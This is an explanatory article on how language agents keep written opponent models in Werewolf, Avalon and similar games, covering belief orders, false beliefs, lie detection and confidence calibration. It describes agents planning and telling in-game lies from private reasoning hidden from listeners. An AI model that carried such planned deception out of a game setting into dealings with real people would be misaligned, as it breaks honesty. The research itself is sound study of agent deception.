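# How explicit opponent modelling fails in deceptive language agents

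## What is an explicit opponent model, and what does a deceiving agent use it for?

An explicit opponent model is a separate, readable record of what an artificial agent thinks about who the other players in a game are and what they know, believe or intend. The record may be a set of notes in plain English, a table or a list of probabilities, and the agent's software feeds it into the next decision. Such a record is especially useful in social deduction games, where an informed minority hides its roles and the majority tries to find it by discussion and voting. The minority has to deceive to win, and to deceive it needs some idea of which players are dangerous and what they already believe.

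### The rules of Werewolf and Avalon

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a seven-player version of Werewolf with two Werewolves, one Seer, one Doctor and three Villagers. The software deals the roles at random. The Werewolves know each other, while everyone else knows only their own role. The Seer, the Doctor and the Villagers form one team.

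At night, the Werewolves pick a player to kill. The Seer picks a player and learns whether that player is a Werewolf. The Doctor picks a player to protect, possibly themselves, without knowing the Werewolves' target. If the Doctor protects the target, nobody dies. In the morning, the players learn only who died or that nobody did. Dead players leave at once, and their roles stay secret. The survivors then speak once each in numerical order, from player 0 to player 6, and may claim any role. Then everyone votes at the same time, for one player or for nobody. The player with the most votes leaves, also without revealing their role, and ties are broken at random. The Werewolves win as soon as there are as many of them as other survivors, and the other team wins when both Werewolves are out.

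In Avalon, the evil players sabotage quests instead of killing other players. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-player version with four good players (Merlin, Percival and two Loyal Servants of Arthur) and two evil ones (Morgana and the Assassin). Each round, a leader proposes a team for a quest, and the players discuss the proposal and vote on it. If a majority approves, the team members secretly support or sabotage the quest. Good players must support it, and one act of sabotage makes it fail. The good side wins if three of the five quests succeed, and the evil side wins if three fail. Merlin knows who the evil players are. Percival knows which two players are Merlin and Morgana, but cannot tell them apart. When the good side is about to win, the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and the evil side wins if the guess is correct. Merlin must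 therefore hide what he knows while using it to guide the team, although he is on the good side. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out Merlin and the Assassin, which removes the danger of exposing Merlin.

### A record outside the network

A language agent is a program that uses a large language model as its central controller. The program describes the situation to the model in text and turns the model's reply into a vote, a night action or a speech. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) analyses such agents in terms of their preferences, beliefs and reasoning. An explicit opponent model is a written part of the agent's beliefs.

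Designs differ in what writes the opponent model. In Xu and colleagues' design, the language model fills in four fields for each player: the most likely role, a confidence from 5 (a random guess) to 10 (certainty), the reasoning, and the numbers of the supporting observations. The software converts the role and confidence into a reliability score, and it files a player's statements under "potential truths" only if that score is above 6. An early wrong guess about a player can therefore affect how the agent interprets everything that player says afterwards.

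Other designs track beliefs about players' roles outside the language model. *CSP4SDG* (2025) computes a probability for every pairing of player and role from game events and players' utterances. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), the language model handles conversation in Avalon, while a separate probabilistic model tracks beliefs about roles. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, keep role probabilities in an external layer that they can either show to the agent or withhold and use only for evaluation. Withheld probabilities cannot affect the agent's decisions.

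These records are text or numbers that a researcher can read, score against the true roles, correct or delete. They are distinct from the numerical states a language model computes as it processes text, which may carry information about the other players whether or not anyone asks for notes. The records also may not reflect the network's reasoning. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) warn in *Beyond Successful Play* that when a model writes down a prediction and then a move, the order of the text does not establish that the prediction caused the move. Saying that an agent "believes" something is therefore shorthand for saying that its record contains it.

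### From observation to message

Take a game of seven-player Werewolf in which players 3 and 6 are the Werewolves. In the first night they attacked player 0, the Doctor happened to protect player 0, and the morning announcement was that nobody had died. Players 0, 1 and 2 have spoken. It is now player 3's turn, and its record contains these lines:

- Player 1 is the Seer: 0.6.
- Player 4 suspects me of being a Werewolf: 0.3.
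- Plan: claim to be the Doctor.

The 0.3 is player 3's probability that player 4 holds the suspicion at all. It does not measure how strong the suspicion is.

The steps that lead to player 3's lie start with what it can observe. In the Werewolf environment of Gao and colleagues, the software shows each agent the public events, the private events its role entitles it to see, the list of living players and the legal moves, but not the true roles. Player 3 therefore knows its partner and last night's target, but relies mainly on speeches for everything else.

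The agent forms its belief state, the content of the record at one moment, from these observations. Before anyone speaks, player 3 knows that the Seer is one of five players, so each has a probability of 0.2. Suppose player 1 then vouches for player 5 with more certainty than a Villager could have. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, this remark raises player 1's probability to 0.6 only if the Seer is six times as likely as another player to make it. If player 1 never vouched for anyone, and nothing else suggests that player 1 is the Seer, an entry of 0.6 is a hallucinated belief, meaning that nothing the agent observed supports it. If the remark was real but weak evidence, the entry is overstated. An agent that overstates its beliefs is badly calibrated, so over many games the players to whom it gives 0.6 will turn out to be the Seer less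 than 60% of the time.

The agent's plan should follow from its belief state. Xie and colleagues, who study a two-action game of hide-and-seek, split each decision into the history so far, a forecast of the opponent's next action, the best reply to that forecast, the action taken and the payoff. The split matters because an agent can forecast well without acting on the forecast. Player 3's probability of 0.6 for player 1 is a reason to attack player 1 tonight rather than player 5, whose probability is 0.1 if the other four players share the remainder equally. An agent that often acts against its beliefs has low belief-action consistency. A single departure need not be a mistake, since the Doctor may be guarding player 1. Gao and colleagues therefore distinguish harmful deviations from justified overrides and from strategic moves such as misdirection.

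Next, player 3 reasons in private and then speaks. Xu and colleagues' prompt requires the reasoning and the statement in separate fields, and the other players see only the statement. When player 3 claims to be the Doctor as planned, it intentionally contradicts its own beliefs. If it plans to claim to be the Doctor but claims to be the Seer instead, the difference is a mistake. Both are belief-message mismatches, so an observer needs to see the plan to tell a lie from a mistake.

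Role leakage, the unintended exposure of one's role or private knowledge, occurs at the same point. A Werewolf who says "I am the Doctor and I protected player 0" is telling a good lie, because it explains why nobody died. But it would be a serious mistake for a Werewolf who claims no role to mention that player 0 was lucky to survive, because only the Doctor and the Werewolves can know whom the Werewolves attacked.

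Finally, the message changes what the listeners believe, and their speeches and votes become the next observations. Player 3 can misjudge that change, or use a lot of computation on what player 4 thinks player 3 thinks for little gain.

### Why beliefs about roles are not enough

Saad and colleagues define deception as deliberately getting a target to adopt or keep a belief that the deceiver considers false, to further the deceiver's own goal. This definition involves both the deceiver's and the target's beliefs, but a list of probable roles covers only the deceiver's.

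Listeners will react differently to the Doctor claim. A Villager cannot check it directly, but the real Doctor knows at once that player 3 is lying. If player 1 is the Seer, it may have checked player 3 in the night, in which case no claim will persuade it. The claim may lead player 4 to drop its suspicion or to voice it. Speaking order also matters, because a real Doctor who is player 0, 1 or 2 has no turn left before the vote, whereas player 4 or 5 could still contradict player 3 aloud. To choose the lie, player 3 therefore needs beliefs about roles (who is the Doctor?) and about other players' beliefs (who would accept the claim, and who already doubts player 3?).

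In a sample from Xu and colleagues, an agent playing a Werewolf bases a lie only on its beliefs about other players' roles. It reasons that player 1 is probably the Seer and that casting suspicion on player 1 would help the Werewolves. It then drafts a statement claiming to be the Seer and to have found that player 1 is a Werewolf. Its private reasoning includes a goal and a guess about player 1's role, but no estimate of who the other players think the Seer is, even though the lie's success depends on that.

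Saad and colleagues place the deceiver one order of reasoning above the target. An investigator who wants to catch the deceiver must then model how the deceiver models the investigator, and each side pushes the other to a higher order. This escalation has no limit in principle, though Saad and colleagues cite behavioural models in which people mostly stop at the first or second order.

### Counting orders of belief

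Verbrugge (2013), in *Logic in the Lab*, gives the usual recursive definition: order zero concerns facts about the world, and order k+1 models reasoning of order k. For a written record this becomes a simple count. The order of an entry is the number of nested beliefs in its content, leaving out the belief of the agent that keeps the record. Write B4(p) for "player 4 believes p". Player 3's record can then hold entries such as these:

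- Order zero, a role belief: player 1 is the Seer.
- First order: B4(player 3 is a Werewolf).
- Second order: B1(B3(player 1 is the Seer)), that is, player 1 believes that player 3 takes player 1 for the Seer.

Player 3 can use the second-order entry to predict what the Seer will do. A Seer that believes the Werewolves have identified it has little left to gain from hiding, so player 3 should expect it to reveal what it knows at the next opportunity.

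Researchers number the same belief differently, often because some also count the belief of the agent keeping the record. In Verbrugge's example, Bob knows that Alice knows that he wrote a novel under a pseudonym. Verbrugge calls this second-order, counting both Bob's knowledge and Alice's. Bob's own record would say "Alice knows that I wrote it", which is first-order. Wang and colleagues similarly number the steps of ReCon, their prompting method for Avalon. Its "first-order perspective" is a guess at other players' roles, and its "second-order perspective" is a guess at how others will see the speaker. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) likewise uses "first-order role beliefs" for what is measured by MafiaScope, a tool that questions agents about roles during games of Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf.

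| Who uses the term | Term | Example from player 3's side | Order by the count above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | First-order perspective | Player 1 is the Seer | Zero |
| Wang and colleagues | Second-order perspective | How will the others take my Doctor claim? | First |
| *Confident at the moment of action* | First-order role belief | Player 1 is the Seer | Zero |
| Verbrugge | Second-order attribution | "Player 3 knows that player 4 knows..." | First, in player 3's own record |
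| Saad and colleagues | First-order belief attribution | What does player 4 believe? | First |
| Saad and colleagues | Second-order influence attribution | What does player 4 want me to believe? | Second, with a wish as the outer attitude |
| Xie and colleagues | ToM0, ToM1, ToM2 | Labels for whole opponents | Highest order the opponent uses: zero, first, second |
| Level-k theory | Level 0, 1, 2 | Labels for strategies | No fixed equivalent |

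Level-k theory models how people play games. A level-0 player follows a simple habit, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, and a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1. The levels describe strategies, so a level-1 player has to predict what the opponent will do but doesn't need a record of what the opponent believes.

### Where belief states come from

The belief state predates language models. It comes from the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a mathematical account of planning by an agent that cannot see the full state of its surroundings. The agent's belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states, which it revises after each action and observation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, explain that this is convenient because the distribution summarises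 everything in the agent's past observations that bears on its next choice. They illustrate it with a game in which one door hides a prize and another hides a tiger. Opening the prize door earns 10, opening the tiger door loses 100, and listening for the tiger loses 1. With a single move left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one.

In Werewolf the hidden roles never change, which reduces the revision to one line:

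b′(r) ∝ Pr(o | r) × b(r)

Here r is one possible assignment of roles, b(r) is its old probability, b′(r) is its new one, and Pr(o | r) is the chance of observing o if r were true. The agent then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. There are few assignments to track, since Player 3 knows who both Werewolves are and has only 20 left to consider, while a Villager has 180.

A plain POMDP treats other agents as noise in the environment. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP adds models of those agents to the hidden state, and these models may cover the agents' beliefs, including beliefs about others. Its levels start in the same place as the count above, with a level-0 belief that disregards the other agent (*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, 2023). To plan well at higher levels, an agent has to simulate how its actions may change the other agent's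 belief, as player 3 does before claiming to be the Doctor. The nesting can continue forever, so programs have to limit its depth. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) works with finitely nested interactive POMDPs, and *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) simplifies the recursion further with an idea from the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k theory.

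Research on machine theory of mind approaches the same problem from psychology, where "theory of mind" means the ability to attribute mental states to others. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) calls the Bayesian approach the mainstream way of handling uncertainty in this field.

Language agents have adopted the belief state more readily than the formula for revising it. A separate program can apply the formula, but someone has to supply Pr(o | r), the probability that a Seer would talk as player 1 did, which the rules of Werewolf do not specify. When the language model instead rewrites its own notes, the new entry need not follow from the old one and the latest observation.

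## How do agents come to hold false beliefs about other players?

Researchers first proposed the written belief state as a remedy for false beliefs. Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, gave three agents a cooperative task in which none had a reason to lie. The agents had to find five bombs in five rooms and defuse each by using coloured wire cutters in the right order. Each agent could see the room it was in and where its teammates were, and depended on their messages for the rest. Each prompt held the rules and only the last two rounds of play.

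GPT-4 agents sometimes searched for a bomb the team had already defused, or announced a bomb's colour sequence without having inspected it. Li and colleagues attributed these hallucinations mainly to the lack of an explicit belief state, so they had other GPT-4 agents write down what they knew about the rooms and bombs, update the text after each observation and keep it in the prompt. They also asked the agents questions about who knew what, and human annotators judged the answers.

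| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with a written belief state |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed to defuse all the bombs | 28.3 | 12.3 |
| Valid actions | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Correct answers about the agent's own knowledge | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| Correct first-order answers (does Charlie know what is in Room 5?) | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Correct second-order answers (does Charlie know that I know?) | 64.3% | 69.4% |

Li and colleagues report a 50.7% cut in the share of invalid actions, from 28.2% to 13.9%. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) repeats the figure when discussing hallucination. But invalid actions are those the rules forbid, such as walking to a room with no connecting hallway. The figure does not count hallucinations directly, since the rules allow an agent to look for a bomb that has already been defused. The written text also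 gave the agents a memory longer than two rounds, which may explain much of the gain, and Li and colleagues ran only three trials per condition. Most importantly, the text described rooms and bombs, and Li and colleagues suggest recording what teammates know as a later step.

Later experiments add players with something to hide. An agent's record of these players can be false because the agent invented an event, took a lie as evidence, misunderstood what another player wanted, or treated its own earlier guess as fact.

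### Events that never happened

An agent that writes down its beliefs can still invent them. In one of Li and colleagues' games, Alpha told the team that it was moving to Room 8, which it could not reach. Li and colleagues then asked Alpha whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew what was in Room 8. A correct answer had to take into account that Alpha never got there. An agent with a written belief state replied that Charlie "might assume that I would eventually learn about the contents of Room 8". The agent had remembered its plan but overlooked that the move had failed.

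In Werewolf, an agent may similarly base an entry about another player on a speech nobody made. A program can check for this by searching the transcript, which is easy when agents cite the observations behind each guess, as those of Xu and colleagues do.

Checking a citation reveals whether an agent invented an event, but not whether it drew a bad inference from a real one. The errors that Sarıtaş and colleagues collect from earlier tests include confusing the order of events and seeing a cause where there is none. Both would mislead an agent in Werewolf. If player 4 accused player 3 before the Seer spoke, the accusation is independent evidence, but if player 4 spoke afterwards, player 4 may only have repeated what the Seer said. If player 0 criticises player 3 and dies the next night, player 3 is not necessarily the killer, since a Werewolf might have killed player 0 to frame player 3.

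### Lies taken as evidence

Alpha's message about Room 8 was a mistake, but it gave Charlie false evidence just as a lie would. Li and colleagues warn that such messages can quickly spread a false belief through a team. In a social deduction game, some players send false messages on purpose, so a listener has to consider how likely a player in each role is to make a given claim.

Suppose player 3 claims to be the Doctor, and player 4, a Villager, has no other evidence. One of the six other players is the Doctor and two are Werewolves, so before the claim player 3 was twice as likely to be a Werewolf as the Doctor. Suppose also that a real Doctor makes this claim 30% of the time, a Werewolf 15% of the time and anyone else never. By Bayes' rule, player 3 is now equally likely to be the Doctor or a Werewolf. Player 4 should lean towards believing the claim only if a Doctor is more than twice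 as likely as a Werewolf to make it. An agent that simply writes "player 3 is the Doctor" has not compared these likelihoods.

Measurements of how well agents spot lies vary widely. *WOLF* (2025) describes a Werewolf environment in which agents reason in private notes before they speak. According to figures cited in *Confident at the moment of action*, WOLF's Werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, and the other players judged statements correctly about 52% of the time. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) uses the same software for a ten-player game and reports much higher detection rates. Werewolves running on GPT-4.1 labelled at least 99% of their own statements deceptive, and on average 82–86% of listeners agreed. Listeners were also too suspicious of honest players. Depending on the model, an average of 8–28% of them flagged a Villager's statement as deceptive, while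 Villagers labelled at most 7% of their own statements that way. Both environments treat the speaking model's own label as the ground truth for whether a statement is deceptive.

An agent that can label lies when asked may still let them change its beliefs. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures that change using 200 seven-player Werewolf games and 40 configurations of openly available models. A model reads a game up to an accusation, as a surviving player on the village team, and rates the accuser and the accused from −3 to +3. It then reads the accusation and reports how far each rating moves. The researchers know both players' roles, so they can identify when a Werewolf's false accusation turns the model against an innocent player.

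A listener can also recognise a lie and still draw the conclusion that the liar wants. Mittal's game includes a Jester, who wins if the other players vote it out, so it lies to look like a Werewolf. In one set of ten games, Jesters running on DeepSeek-V3.1 labelled 55 of their 88 statements as fabrications. On average, 93% of listeners flagged these statements as deceptive, and they rated them 0.80 for suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the reaction the Jesters wanted.

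### Wrong theories of what a player wants

Mittal's game has six Villagers, a Doctor, two Werewolves and a Jester. Mittal left out the Seer because its nightly checks would give the Villagers a reliable signal. The Jester wins, and everyone else loses, if the players vote it out. It loses if the Werewolves kill it at night or if it survives to the end. Mittal states this rule in every player's prompt, so the other players know what the Jester wants without knowing who it is. The prompts also warn the other roles that someone who looks too suspicious may be the Jester.

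GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B played 20 games each, with the same model in all ten seats of a game. The Jester won 33 of the 60 games, the Villagers 22 and the Werewolves 5. The Jester's win rate ranged from 30% to 70% across six sets of ten games, and only four of those sets fall within the 60–70% range reported in Mittal's abstract.

The Werewolves' votes are the most informative result. A Werewolf knows its partner, so any other player who looks suspicious is either the Jester or an innocent player wrongly suspected. Voting out an innocent player helps the Werewolves, but voting out the Jester loses them the game at once. Yet on the first day at least one Werewolf voted against the Jester in 60–70% of GPT-4.1's games, 30–40% of Llama's and 20–30% of DeepSeek's. Thirteen of GPT-4.1's 20 games ended that day with the Werewolves joining the vote against the Jester.

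Each player name kept the same role throughout these games, so the models might have been reacting to the names. Mittal repeated about 60 games on GPT-4.1, reshuffling the roles every time. The problem persisted. In the half of those games where the Jester could read lessons from earlier ones, the rate of such votes rose to 93%.

Mittal concludes that the models vote for whoever looks most suspicious without taking that player's goal into account. As a control, Mittal replaced the Jester with another Villager, and GPT-4.1's village side won all 11 games, compared with 35% with the Jester in play. This comparison is weaker evidence for Mittal's conclusion than it looks. If the Villagers knew which three players were the two Werewolves and the Jester, but could not tell the three apart, they might vote them out in random order. They would then win only if both Werewolves went before the Jester,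 which has a probability of 2/3 × 1/2, or one third. This calculation ignores deaths at night, but it suggests that a village could reason well from ambiguous evidence and still do no better than GPT-4.1 did.

Unlike the other players, the Werewolves already know who both Werewolves are. On the first day, listeners gave the Jester an average suspicion score of 0.72 and the Villagers 0.31, so a Werewolf could have taken a very high score for anyone but its partner as a sign of the Jester. Mittal thinks the Werewolves could not tell who the Jester was. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts of 54 finished games and guessed the roles, it identified Villagers 84% of the time but the Jester only 25% of the time, which Mittal treats as chance. When it guessed from a Werewolf's point of view, it identified the Jester 26% of the time. Mittal infers that nothing in the transcripts distinguishes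 a Jester from a Werewolf. But DeepSeek-V3.1 was also one of the players, so it may miss the same cues they did. A Werewolf also only has to distinguish the Jester from the Villagers and the Doctor.

Mittal also counts killing the Jester at night as self-sabotage, which brings GPT-4.1's total to 19 of 20 games. That count is disputable because Mittal tells the Werewolves in their prompt that they can kill the Jester at night, and doing so uses up one kill but removes the risk of losing to the Jester.

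The Jesters could learn what their listeners would believe. In half of the games, the Jester read a list of lessons that the same model had written after earlier games. With the lessons, the Jester's wins out of 10 rose from 3 to 7 for DeepSeek and from 4 to 6 for Llama, but fell from 7 to 6 for GPT-4.1. In the reshuffled games, the lessons helped GPT-4.1 too, raising its Jester's win rate from 63% to 93%. One of DeepSeek's lessons, a plan about first-order beliefs, was to vote against someone other than the main suspect to look like a Werewolf, but only after the main suspect had gone, to avoid looking like a Villager. For DeepSeek and Llama, the Jester's extra wins came from games that the Villagers would otherwise have won, since the Werewolves had won almost no games without the lessons.

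Models also misread opponents in games without hidden roles or conversation. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the model held a wrong view of its opponent at the end of almost half the rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move.

### Inferring beliefs when the goals are known

The hide-and-seek game of Xie and colleagues involves no lies and leaves no doubt about the players' goals. Two players choose between two actions at the same time, for 50 rounds in a live match. The seeker gains a point if the actions match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The language model plays against programs. ToM0 learns how often the language model picks each action, while ToM1 and ToM2 also model how a simpler learner would adapt. Other programs follow habits, such as repeating an action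 after a win and switching after a loss. Since ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2 calculate their beliefs explicitly, Xie and colleagues can check whether what a language model reports about them is true.

They score two numbers:

- q is the probability that the opponent will choose action 1.
- b is the probability that the opponent assigns to the language model choosing action 1.

A report of b is therefore a first-order belief. Its error is the mean squared difference between the report and the program's true value, and the baseline is a constant guess of 0.5. A correct report nearly determines the best move. An opponent that hides will avoid the action it expects from the language model, and an opponent that seeks will copy it. In both cases, the model's best choice is the action the opponent does not expect.

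An agent can learn to play better without learning to forecast its opponent well, because every forecast on the same side of 0.5 leads to the same move. Against ToM2, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B averaged −13.5 points per match as seeker and −14.4 as hider. After training on the best moves, it averaged +2.3 and −1.2. Xie and colleagues trained another version to also name the opponent's strategy and next action, and it improved in both roles too. But when they asked this version for b on six short histories, its error was 0.016, compared with 0.011 for the constant guess. Increasing model size did not help either, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored lower against ToM2 than the 3-billion-parameter one in both roles.

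Training the model directly on q worked, as long as Xie and colleagues also told it the opponent's type and settings. Its error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, far below the 0.059 error of a constant guess. When they withheld that information on a new set of histories, the error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. They then trained the model further, leaving the information out of half the examples. Its error without the information was then about a third lower than after the same amount of training that always included it. Forecasts improved for ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse for ToM0. Agents in a social deduction game get no such description of their opponents, so the results without it are the relevant ones.

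Xie and colleagues also tested whether models play better if, before each move, they write down the opponent's strategy, its next action and the best reply. GPT-5.4 gained 9.0 points per match as hider against ToM2 (95% interval 3.9 to 14.1), but its gain of 1.7 as seeker could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-32B lost 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider against the program that repeats a move after a win and switches after a loss. The Qwen comparison is rough because it uses separate, older runs, and one of the hider prompts was ambiguous.

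The written steps did not always fit together. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B named a best action that followed from its own forecast in only 394 of 1,000 decisions as seeker, compared with 959 as hider. Xie and colleagues trained another version by rewarding accurate forecasts and consistent steps, and its steps were consistent more than 99% of the time. Yet the forecasts it reasoned from were less accurate than the constant guess, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.078.

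The main test of GPT-5.4 used 24 recorded ten-round histories, which gave 216 decisions. The forecast error was 0.064 when the model reported only its forecast, q, and 0.059 when it also reported the opponent's belief, b. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.015 to +0.008, so asking for b did not reliably improve the forecast. The reports of b were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%, with an error of 0.027 against 0.013, or a typical miss of about 16 percentage points instead of 11.

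Xie and colleagues then replaced GPT-5.4's own report of b with the true value in 54 decisions from six histories. The error of its forecasts fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and its choices matched the best action in 52 of the 54 decisions (96.3%), up from 36 (66.7%). True values of b also led to better choices than values taken from other histories, so GPT-5.4 was using the value it was given, not just responding to the presence of one. Choosing well with b known does not take sophisticated reasoning, because the model need only do what the opponent does not expect. But GPT-5.4 could not reliably work out b from the moves. The histories were fixed, so the test does not show how well the model would have done once the opponent reacted to its choices.

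### Old guesses treated as facts

In the main test, GPT-5.4 worked from the history alone each time. An agent that keeps a record also reads its own earlier estimates. The Werewolf prompts in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) contain the line "Your current trust belief is", followed by the agent's latest values. The night template adds the roles that players have claimed or implied but has no slot for their speeches, so the agent sees its old belief without the remarks that led to it.

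This makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, one remark multiplied the odds that player 1 is the Seer by six, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose player 3 reads the 0.6 the next day, sees the same remark in a summary and multiplies the odds by six again. The odds rise from 3:2 to 9:1, and the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, without any new evidence.

Mittal's software also shows listeners earlier assessments of a speaker when they rate that speaker's new statement, and Mittal suggests that early judgements persist. Among Llama's Jesters that had read the lessons, average first-day suspicion was 0.78 in games they won and 0.69 in games they lost. For DeepSeek's Jesters with lessons, the difference was slightly reversed (0.64 and 0.66). A simpler explanation for the Llama result is that a Jester that is good at looking guilty would both draw suspicion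 early and win.

*Belief Memory* (2026) traces self-reinforcing errors in general-purpose agents to memories that store each conclusion as certain. An agent that records only "player 1 is the Seer" loses the possibility that player 5 is, so it has no alternative to return to when the evidence changes. *Belief Memory* proposes storing the competing conclusions with their probabilities.

Probabilities help only if the agent revises them properly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B and found that their beliefs became less coherent over long interactions. The models put too much weight on the first or the latest observations and reacted less to new evidence over time. Their internal states could also hold substantially more accurate beliefs than the ones they stated, so a false stated belief does not always mean that the model lacks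 the right information. The paper recommends adding these internal beliefs to the prompt and continually checking that the beliefs are coherent.

In an older experiment, Xie and colleagues measured how much a trained model's accuracy fell when its own guesses were fed back into it. When the model built each forecast on its own previous estimates, its Brier score was 0.271, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. When it was given the true previous values instead, it scored 0.235 on the same observations.

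Feedback did little harm when GPT-5.4 had exact rules for revising its estimate. Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's learning rules, its own previous estimate of the opponent's state and the latest moves. It forecast q to within 0.001 in all 52 recorded decisions, with two more missing because one run ended early. Werewolf has no such rules for interpreting speech, whether the language model or a separate probabilistic program does the inference.

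In a small pilot, Xie and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 report q alone, q and b, or q, b and a more deeply nested belief, each with or without memory of its earlier answers. With memory, adding b lowered the forecast error from 0.042 to 0.035. When the model had memory and reported all three, its error for b was still 0.028, compared with 0.012 for the constant guess.

The pilot used only six histories, one for each combination of role and opponent, and Xie and colleagues calculated no intervals for it. Its apparent gain is hard to rely on because an earlier test on six histories had also suggested an improvement, with a chain of reasoning about beliefs cutting the error from 0.050 to 0.041, but the larger test with 24 histories found only the uncertain difference between 0.064 and 0.059. Xie and colleagues could not score the more deeply nested belief because the simulator had no single value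 to compare it with.

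## How far can an agent's stated confidence be trusted?

A false entry in an agent's record does less damage if the agent gives it a low probability. If player 3 is only 30% sure that player 1 is the Seer, it has a reason to keep watching the other players. But the probability is a useful warning only if it tends to be low when the entry is wrong. Researchers can check this by comparing many stated probabilities with the true roles.

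### Scoring a stated probability

If an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. The most common measure of such claims is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better.

Suppose player 4, a Villager, gives a probability of 0.9 that player 1 is the Seer. If player 1 is not the Seer, the claim scores 0.9², or 0.81. If player 4 instead says 0.6 and player 1 is the Seer, the claim scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. With no information, player 4 would give each of the six other players a probability of 1/6. Five of those claims would score 0.028 each and the claim about the real Seer would score 0.694, for an average of 0.139.

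A fair comparison scores all six entries every time. The table assumes that player 4 divides the remaining probability equally among the other five players.

| Player 4's record | Score if player 1 is the Seer | Score if not | How often player 1 must be the Seer for the record to beat a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for player 1, 0.02 for each other player | 0.002 | 0.295 | More than 53% of the time |
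| 0.6 for player 1, 0.08 for each other player | 0.032 | 0.205 | More than 38% of the time |
| 1/6 for each player | 0.139 | 0.139 | |

An agent that states 0.9 confidence but is right 60% of the time still beats the uniform guess, with an average score of 0.119 (lower is better). Stating 0.6 would improve its average to 0.101.

This holds in general. If a claim is true with probability p and the agent states q, the expected score for that claim is:

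p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term reflects how uncertain the claim is, and the agent cannot change it by stating a different number. The second term is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when q equals p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) uses the Brier score for this reason to compare the stated confidence of 15 frontier models.

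### Confident captures in Regent Chess

Joshi's *Confident at the moment of action* tested stated confidence in Regent Chess, a chess variant he designed. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent, the piece that holds royal status. The king starts as the Regent, but from their fourth turn players can secretly transfer the status to another piece, and they can do so again after 15 further moves. The software logs each transfer, so Joshi could check afterwards where the Regent had been at any point.

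On every turn, the language model saw the board, its own past moves and the location of its own Regent. It returned a move and a probability distribution over the location of the opponent's Regent. The model listed the most likely squares and assigned the remaining probability to all other pieces. The opponent was a fixed program that did not adapt to the model's beliefs.

The main model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Joshi chose for its low cost. When it captured a piece that it had said was at least 50% likely to be the Regent, it was right in 0 of 22 cases in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in the second, for a total of 1 in 62 (1.6%). Over all scored captures, its Brier score was 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for a uniform guess over the opponent's remaining pieces. Its score was about 7.1 times the baseline in both batches.

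The uniform guess looks so good partly because players tend to capture exposed pieces, which Joshi notes are less likely to be the Regent. With ten pieces left, a uniform guess gives the captured piece a probability of 0.1 and scores 0.01 whenever that piece is not the Regent. Any low probability would score well on such a sample, so the ratio of seven overstates how much worse the model's beliefs were in general.

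The selection effect is a weaker excuse for the 61 wrong guesses, because the model could see which pieces were exposed when it stated its probabilities, and a calibrated player would have lowered those probabilities accordingly. Joshi also scored every square the model named on every turn, whether or not the model captured anything there. He left out the opening moves, when the rules still guarantee that the king is the Regent. The model's Brier score was still worse than that of a uniform guess, by 0.059 in one batch and 0.070 in the other.

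Locating the Regent may have been impossible. Once the status could move, none of the predictors that Joshi tested reliably beat a uniform guess, including a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal state. The opponent chose when to transfer the status almost at random. The experiment therefore shows that the model's stated confidence was too high, since it should have spread its probability thinly over many pieces. It does not show that the model overlooked clues.

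Flash-Lite may also be an unusually poor model for this purpose. According to Joshi, *ConfidenceBench* ranked it the worst calibrated of its 15 models. He replies that a generally miscalibrated model would do badly everywhere, whereas about 99% of Flash-Lite's excess error at captures came from its high-confidence claims. This reply is not convincing, because the errors are squared. A wrong claim at 0.9 adds 0.81 to the error and a wrong claim at 0.2 adds only 0.04, so ordinary overconfidence would produce much the same concentration.

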